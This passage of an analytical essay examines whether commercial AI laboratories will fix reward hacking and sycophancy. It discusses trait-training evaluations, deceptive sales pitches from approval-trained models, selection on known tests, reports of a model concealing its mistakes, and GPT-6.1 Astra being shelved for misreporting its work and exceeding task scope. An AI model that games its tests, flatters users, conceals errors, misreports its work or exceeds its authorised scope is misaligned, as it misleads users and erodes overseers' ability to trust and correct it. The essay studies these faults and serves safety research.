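Some of the improvement came with more refusals. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chat. When the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measured traits that it had trained on. Without those seven, the average gain is 0.061, and some of the evaluations most relevant to deception hardly changed:

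| Evaluation, neither model refusing | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in the model's reasoning | 0.613 | 0.610 |
| Deception about images and other media | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Scheming | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 0.050 | 0.122 |
| Hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.145 | 0.364 |

Higher scores are better. Refusing can be the right response in these tests, so this comparison may miss some real improvements. Even the large gain on impossible coding tasks depends on how misconduct is measured. In a separate analysis of how easily a monitor could detect misconduct, the two models misbehaved on these tasks at similar rates, 49.7 and 47.3 percent.

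Jagadeesh and colleagues also considered whether the model had merely become better at recognizing tests. On 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, it improved on 14, by an average of 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 evaluations works out to about 11.5 points. The smaller gain could mean that realistic prompts left less room for improvement, or that part of the effect depends on the model detecting that it is being evaluated.

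### What would reconcile the findings

The Anthropic and OpenAI training experiments may be two examples of the same process. If training changes a model's general character, rewarding cheating would make the model behave worse in many settings, and rewarding candour would make it behave better. On this view, the grader gap grew during the o3 run because the run had no safety training, and a small share of trait data might have prevented this.

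The trait-trained model may instead have learned what graders like. A reward-seeking model that had learned to expect credit for candour could get much the same scores, at least when it suspected that someone was grading.

Measuring the grader gap in Jagadeesh and colleagues' two models would help decide between these explanations. Researchers could fine-tune some copies of each model on documents saying that the grader rewards completion above all else, and other copies on documents saying the reverse, then give them all the promise test. If the trait-trained model mostly kept its promises under both sets of documents, its honesty would not depend much on what it expected the grader to reward. If its gap was as large as the baseline's, the trait training would have mainly changed those expectations.

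Character training may also fail to prevent cheating when the reward still favours it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained gpt-oss-20b to have a particular character and then rewarded it in coding environments that it could hack. The character training did not stop it from learning to hack. This doesn't contradict the OpenAI result, since trait data may work when most of the other rewards are sound and fail when they strongly favour cheating. If so, a developer that cared only about honesty would still have to fix the worst rewards.

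The most direct test of whether a fix carries over would start four training runs from the same checkpoint. Two would use the current judge and two a better one, and one run in each pair would include trait data. Researchers would record each run's peak in open-ended quality, then measure sycophancy, false reports and the grader gap at that peak and after equal amounts of training. Comparing the runs after equal training would show the effect of the better judge alone, while comparing them at their peaks would show the effect of using the better judge to train for longer.

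## Why a laboratory may solve the first problem and leave the second

A leading laboratory could afford those four training runs. Whether it would act on the results depends on what it stands to gain. One argument predicts that commercial laboratories will work hard on the capability limit and neglect the exploitation that reaches users. The argument assumes no bad intentions, only ordinary attention to what a company can measure and sell, and it has four premises:

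1. A capability limit shows in metrics that laboratories track, and it costs them money.
2. Residual exploitation is what those metrics fail to capture, and users may even reward it.
3. The remedies a laboratory chooses for the capability limit need not remove residual exploitation.
4. Choosing models that look good on known tests favours exploitation that the tests do not detect.

### What a company can see

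When a model stops improving at work that customers pay for, the laboratory's own evaluations usually show it, and customers can move to a competitor. The premise about metrics is plausible to that extent. But some residual exploitation is just as visible. In the comments on Redwood Research's post on misaligned models, someone who runs a software security company describes models that report empty problems when they can't find real ones, such as warning that a service has no login when its designers never meant it to have one. The commenter calls such behaviour a bottleneck to wider adoption. If the models do this because training taught them to report problems whether or not they exist, it is exploitation that reaches users, and a company has a strong reason to fix it.

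Some capability limits are hard to notice. A laboratory that grades open-ended answers with its own judge may see the score rise long after the answers have stopped improving. So whether a laboratory fixes a fault probably depends less on whether the fault limits capability or safety than on whether anybody notices it.

A small calculation makes this more exact. Suppose users notice a fault with probability v. Each time they notice, the company loses L in refunds, complaints or lost custom. Each time they don't, the company gains g, because the faulty answer looked better than an honest one would have. Removing the fault is then worth, per occurrence,

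vL − (1 − v)g,

which is positive only if v is greater than g / (L + g). With the invented values L = 10 and g = 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

| Fault | Chance that the user notices | Value to the company of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | 90% | +8.9 |
| A skipped step in a long task | 30% | +2.3 |
| Flattery that the user enjoys | 5% | −0.45 |

The formula includes harm to the user only if the user notices it. El and Zou (discussed below) make a related point about harm to third parties, whose losses cost a company little unless a court holds it liable.

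The chance of noticing can also change with time. Another commenter points out that much work that is hard to check now becomes easier to check later. Nobody can grade a strategy memo on the day a model writes it, but six months later a company could ask users whether its predictions came true. That would raise v for forecasts, plans and most code. It would raise v little for questions such as whether a research programme is sound, because experts may still disagree years later.

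### Whether users reward flattery

The calculation assumes that an unnoticed fault can benefit the company, and there is experimental evidence of this for sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when a user's request involved deception, illegality or other harm. In three preregistered experiments (ones designed in advance) with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and to repair it.

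The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives regression estimates for an experiment in which participants chatted live with a model. The estimates adjust for each participant's attitude to AI, demographics, personality and experience with AI.

| Participant's rating | Effect of sycophancy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +1.06 | 0.12 |
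| Likelihood of repairing the conflict | −0.51 | 0.14 |
| Quality of the response | +0.38 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.51 | 0.13 |
| Trust in the model's performance | +0.30 | 0.09 |
| Moral trust in the model | +0.31 | 0.10 |

Every estimate is at least three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. After talking to the sycophantic model, people were more certain that they were right and less inclined to make peace. They also rated the model higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that measured only ratings and return visits would have judged the sycophantic model the better product, much as the GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's live tests.

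However, the experiments show that sycophancy can win approval quickly, not that it keeps customers. Participants judged the model after very little use, and the experiments measured whether they intended to return, not whether they did. People who rely on an assistant for months may learn to discount its praise. One reader of Redwood Research's post observes that many people no longer trust a model's criticism of their own work, so they say some fool made it and ask for brutal honesty. Those users have noticed the flattery and find it a nuisance.

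### Models that compete for an audience

Companies use language models to win over buyers, voters and readers, which creates a temptation to mislead them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how training that rewards winning affects a model's honesty.

The experiments used two open models, one Qwen and one Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model produced two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, each with a different life story. One training method taught the model to imitate the version the majority preferred. The other also taught it to predict what the audience had said about both versions. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

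The paper's summary reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and that a 7.5 percent boost in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The simulation has no actual sales. The 6.3 percent means the trained model's pitches beat the original model's in 56.3 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would be a tie. The deception figures are relative increases in rates that were mostly low to begin with. GPT-4o estimated those rates by checking each text against its source.

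| Task and model | Training method | Comparisons won | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Imitation | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Imitation and prediction | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Social media, Qwen | Imitation and prediction | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Imitation and prediction | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The summary pairs figures from different training runs. Its sales gain comes from one training method and its rise in deception from the other. For elections, it pairs one model's 4.9 percent gain in votes with the other model's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation. Disinformation rose with both methods in both models, so the direction of the election result still holds.

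The sales result is also fragile. GPT-4o checked the texts three times. In two of the checks, it found misrepresentation in 2.54 percent of Llama's pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other check. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 sampled pitches, which is reasonable accuracy but not enough to support a difference of a third of a percentage point.

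The evidence that Qwen's disinformation increased is much stronger. In all three checks, it rose from between 1.56 and 1.76 percent before training to between 4.69 and 4.89 percent after. In one post, the trained model reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. But Llama's disinformation fell under the same training, and its posts still won more often than before.

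El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models again won more often. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation also rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval can therefore increase deception, but whether it does depends on the model, the training method and the audience.

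A test with human raters confirmed that the gain in approval extended beyond the simulation. People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. GPT-4o had found misrepresentation in only 2.6 percent of that model's descriptions, so the result doesn't show that people preferred to be misled. Falsehood would likewise account for only about 3.1 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained with its posts, even if every additional false post had turned a certain loss into a win.

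A company could therefore probably remove the falsehoods and keep most of the extra engagement, unless the checks missed a good deal of deception. The deception looks more like a by-product that nobody removed than something the audience demanded. The simulated audience had only the competing messages to judge by, but real readers might punish deception because, as El and Zou acknowledge, they can use outside knowledge to recognize a fabrication.

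The law can also penalize deception. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, which could include a pitch that invents a product's material, as one trained model's did. Developers sometimes impose their own limits too. OpenAI rejected the job when El and Zou tried to fine-tune one of its models on election content, but they found no comparable barrier to training for sales or engagement.

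### Repairs chosen with customers in mind

A remedy that solves the capability problem need not solve the safety problem, because several of the remedies compared earlier can leave bad habits in place. A laboratory that wanted to solve both has at least one promising candidate, Jagadeesh and colleagues' training for beneficial traits.

Commercial pressure may push companies towards a different remedy. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expects them to train models on real customer traffic, or on environments modelled on it, because models that slack or cheat are less useful. This would make the reward match the work customers want more closely, but it would also make the reward depend on what customers and staff eventually discover. A model might learn to keep only the hacks that nobody finds, and to pursue outcomes over a longer period than a single task.

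He adds that inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to cheat during training, would work less well here. It works best when the model writes its responses with that permission in the prompt. In real traffic the model has already responded without it, and a developer often can't have the model redo the task because its actions may be irreversible. This is a forecast, not a finding, but it describes how a sincere effort to make a model more useful could leave its least visible faults uncorrected.

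### Selecting on known tests

A laboratory trains many versions of a model and releases the ones that do well on its tests. Redwood Research's post argues that this favours models that exploit their rewards during training without showing it in ordinary use. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory has 100 candidate models and its behaviour tests catch 90 percent of those that exploit their rewards in the situations tested.

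| Kind of model | Candidates | Pass the behaviour tests | Also reach the required quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Exploits where the tests look | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| Exploits only elsewhere | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Share that exploit only elsewhere | 20% | 43% | 52% |

The behaviour tests more than double the shares of both hidden exploiters and honest models. The two groups remain equal in size, so the tests alone give hidden exploiters no advantage over honest models. The advantage comes from the last column, where exploitation helps a model reach the quality score. The premise therefore depends on the extra assumption that the laboratory's measure of quality can also be exploited. This is reasonable for work that only a learned judge can grade, but it may be false for work with a reliable check, in which case selection does what the laboratory hopes.

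Training against a test is riskier than selecting with one, because a model that visibly exploits its reward may learn to hide it. A possible case came up in the discussion of Redwood Research's post. An employee of an AI laboratory noted that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, taken active steps to conceal their mistakes, which the employee called "a terrifying thing to read in a system card". The employee believes that the final version no longer does this, and was very sceptical that it had instead learned to conceal its mistakes better, though the employee did raise that possibility. Another commenter doubted that the behaviour had stopped at all. The absence of further sightings is consistent with either view, so a clean test result does little to settle the question.

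Besides test results, a laboratory has the impressions of staff who use its models every day. Greenblatt concedes that these impressions are somewhat harder to overfit than a benchmark, though he thinks models can certainly overfit to them.

### The case for expecting both repairs

The argument so far may underrate how much reward exploitation hurts business. A model that cheats on its tasks or flatters its users is a worse product, so companies should want to fix it whatever they think about safety. Nishimura-Gasparian raises this counterargument in *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025). There is some evidence for it, since OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

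Anthropic seems to have responded to complaints about unfinished work as well. One commenter on Redwood Research's post had heard, at least a month before the post, about new rules against some of the behaviours Greenblatt describes. The commenter's source was a company that builds training environments for Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a few days after the post, and the commenter found it better at finishing its tasks. Another reader noted that Anthropic claimed improvements in many of the same behaviours when it announced the model. The report about the rules is second-hand, and the announcement is a company's account of its own product, but both fit the view that sloppy work loses customers.

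One example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some of the tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on telling users about its work.

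NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", including a tendency to give up when a task became hard. This is close to what the four premises predict, since a fault that annoys customers had eased while the model had become less honest about its own work. But the argument also predicts that the company would release such a model, and OpenAI withheld it despite having planned to release it to users within weeks.

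How much this counts against the argument depends on why OpenAI did it. Rai notes that AI companies were under growing scrutiny, and that one of OpenAI's experimental models had accessed an Australian health database. Another embarrassing release would have been unusually damaging that month, and OpenAI might have decided differently in a quieter year. More importantly, OpenAI's tests had found the fault. The case is good evidence that a laboratory will sometimes act on deception it detects, but it doesn't show what happens when tests miss the deception. No public account ties the model's faults to a learned reward, either. They could have come from programmatic rewards, poor tracking of permissions, or something else in training.

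Companies have also released models that obviously hack their rewards, despite a commercial interest in avoiding this. Greenblatt writes in his replies under Redwood Research's post that he was wrong to expect companies not to release such models, because he had thought the behaviour would be easy to train away or reduce. A company may want to fix a fault but not know how, or it may decide that customers would rather have a capable model that sometimes cheats than wait for a better one.

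### Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt takes a position between the two sides. In April 2026 he gave about a 70 percent chance that, within a year, the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be among the top few obstacles to a model's usefulness. He gave about a 45 percent chance that it would be virtually eliminated. These estimates imply a roughly 25 percent chance of a large improvement short of elimination.

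These forecasts cover work like his own that is about as hard for future models as his work is for today's. They would not come true if a future model handled today's tasks cleanly but cheated on harder ones. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early without reason than that they would stop overselling, which fits the idea that companies first fix the problems customers can point to.

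He is much less hopeful about work that is very difficult to check, meaning tasks where experts often disagree, no program can grade the result, and checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist in such work. A notice recommending his post explains why the market may not help. Laboratories fix the problems that customers can identify, and customers can't identify the faults in this kind of work. The notice's author doubts that this is the whole story, because someone who switched to a model without the problem might find that all their programs had become more pleasant to use, and stay with it, without being able to name anything that had changed. There would still be some market pressure, but it would be weak and hard for a laboratory to trace to a cause.

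Greenblatt also describes four ways companies might make models reliable enough to automate their own research. Each would affect safety research differently.

| Route | Likely effect on hard-to-check safety work |
|---|---|
| Better grading and data for capability tasks that are fairly easy to verify | Little improvement, except where safety work resembles ordinary machine learning research |
| Concentrating AI research on metrics that are easy to check, and making models extremely good at raising them | None |
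| Methods that help people to supervise work on which they can broadly agree | Helps with parts of it, but not enough to hand the work over to models |
| General methods that carry good behaviour from easy tasks to hard ones | Solves most or all of the problem, unless the models are scheming |

Scheming here means a model deliberately undermining its training and oversight to pursue its own aims. The four-premise argument predicts the first two routes in the table, since a company could succeed commercially by either one while hard-to-check work stayed as unreliable as before. The last route would refute the argument in practice. Greenblatt doesn't say which route is most likely. Overall, he thinks commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch".

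### A reply from inside a laboratory

The employee who discussed Mythos Preview sometimes says that current models are pretty well aligned, a view Greenblatt was arguing against. The employee accepted his description of sloppy and misleading work, and after reading him thinks such work is more common than they had believed, but disagrees with him about what it means.

The employee argues that a few years ago, many researchers thought models this capable might already be pursuing harmful goals across many settings, scheming against their developers, or working out how their training operates in order to get high rewards. In the employee's view, models released by April 2026 did none of these things. They followed simple learned habits that misrepresented their work, and they generally admitted it when asked. Such habits are easier to detect and measure than a deliberate strategy, and less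 likely to do harm beyond making the models less useful on some tasks.

If this is right, it weakens the most alarming part of the argument. Crude habits of exploitation should show up sooner or later in ordinary use, and the company can then work on them. Greenblatt agreed with much of the reply, but he was less sure that OpenAI's models never reason about their graders. The large grader gap that Højmark and colleagues later measured in an unreleased checkpoint of o3 gives his doubt some support. Although he saw good news about the models in the reply, he now considers the companies less competent at managing the problem than he had expected.

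Another participant accepted that developers were making progress on the visible kind of misbehaviour, but doubted that they were doing so as fast as people were adopting models for higher-stakes uses. If a laboratory halves the rate at which its models mislead people, but use more than doubles in the meantime, the models will still mislead more people in total.

### Who pays for sloppy work

The employee and Greenblatt both worry that models may stay poor at work that is difficult to evaluate, including AI safety research. Redwood Research's post argues that sloppy work harms safety research more than capability research. Capability researchers can often check a result by running code or reading a benchmark score. Safety research depends more on conceptual arguments, predictions about systems that don't exist yet, and claims about what goes on inside a model. A model that has learned to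 look successful will do worst on work like this, because it is where apparent success is hardest to distinguish from real success.

Greenblatt thinks the difference is modest for now, but expects it to grow once companies have fixed the faults that matter commercially. Suppose 80 percent of capability research and 40 percent of safety research is easy to check, and a model delivers 70 percent of its potential value on work that is easy to check and 50 percent on the rest. If a commercial fix raises the 70 percent to 100 and changes nothing else, the model goes from 66 to 90 percent of its potential value in capability research and from 58 to 70 percent in safety research, so the gap widens from 8 percentage points to 20.

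| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Value delivered in capability research | 66% | 90% |
| Value delivered in safety research | 58% | 70% |
| Gap | 8 points | 20 points |

Safety research gains from the fix in absolute terms, but it falls further behind. Greenblatt considers this dangerous because he expects developers to hand safety research to models soon, and people would then struggle to judge its quality. He adds that some risks grow with a model's underlying capability, however careful its work is. If sloppiness means researchers need a more capable model to get the same amount of useful work, they take on more risk for the same benefit.

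The size of the gap depends on how much safety research is hard to check, and nobody in the discussion measured that. Much of it is experimental, including most studies of sycophancy and reward hacking, and capability research has conceptual parts too. Researchers can also work around some of the sloppiness by using checklists and having a second model review the work. Greenblatt estimates that measures he tailored to his own tasks resolved about 80 percent of one problem and 50 percent of another, though he doubts that a general-purpose version would do as well. One commenter suspects that the greater danger is a model that tries its hardest, makes honest mistakes on difficult safety questions, and convinces both itself and its users, a problem that better training incentives would not fix.

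### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The argument fails for exploitation that spoils a customer's work or that a laboratory's own tests reveal. Companies lose money on such faults, and the evidence from Opus 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that they sometimes act on them, even late and at some expense. The argument also fails when nobody can judge the work. A laboratory that can't tell good long-term strategy from bad will find the capability limit no easier to detect than the dishonesty, and may well solve neither problem.

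The argument is strongest for work that a laboratory can grade well enough to improve but that most users can't grade well enough to complain about. Medical advice is a likely example. A laboratory can pay physicians to compare answers and then train the model on their verdicts, which improves the advice. But a patient who receives a slightly too reassuring answer will probably be pleased with it and come back. Other examples are mild flattery, omissions from long reports, and falsehoods that harm somebody other than the customer.

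In these cases the laboratory could usually find the problem if it looked. The physicians who grade the advice could also mark where it was evasive or falsely confident, at a small extra cost compared with what the laboratory already spends on them. Whether the laboratory looks depends on pressures other than sales, such as liability, independent audits and the convictions of its own staff, which vary widely between companies and from year to year.
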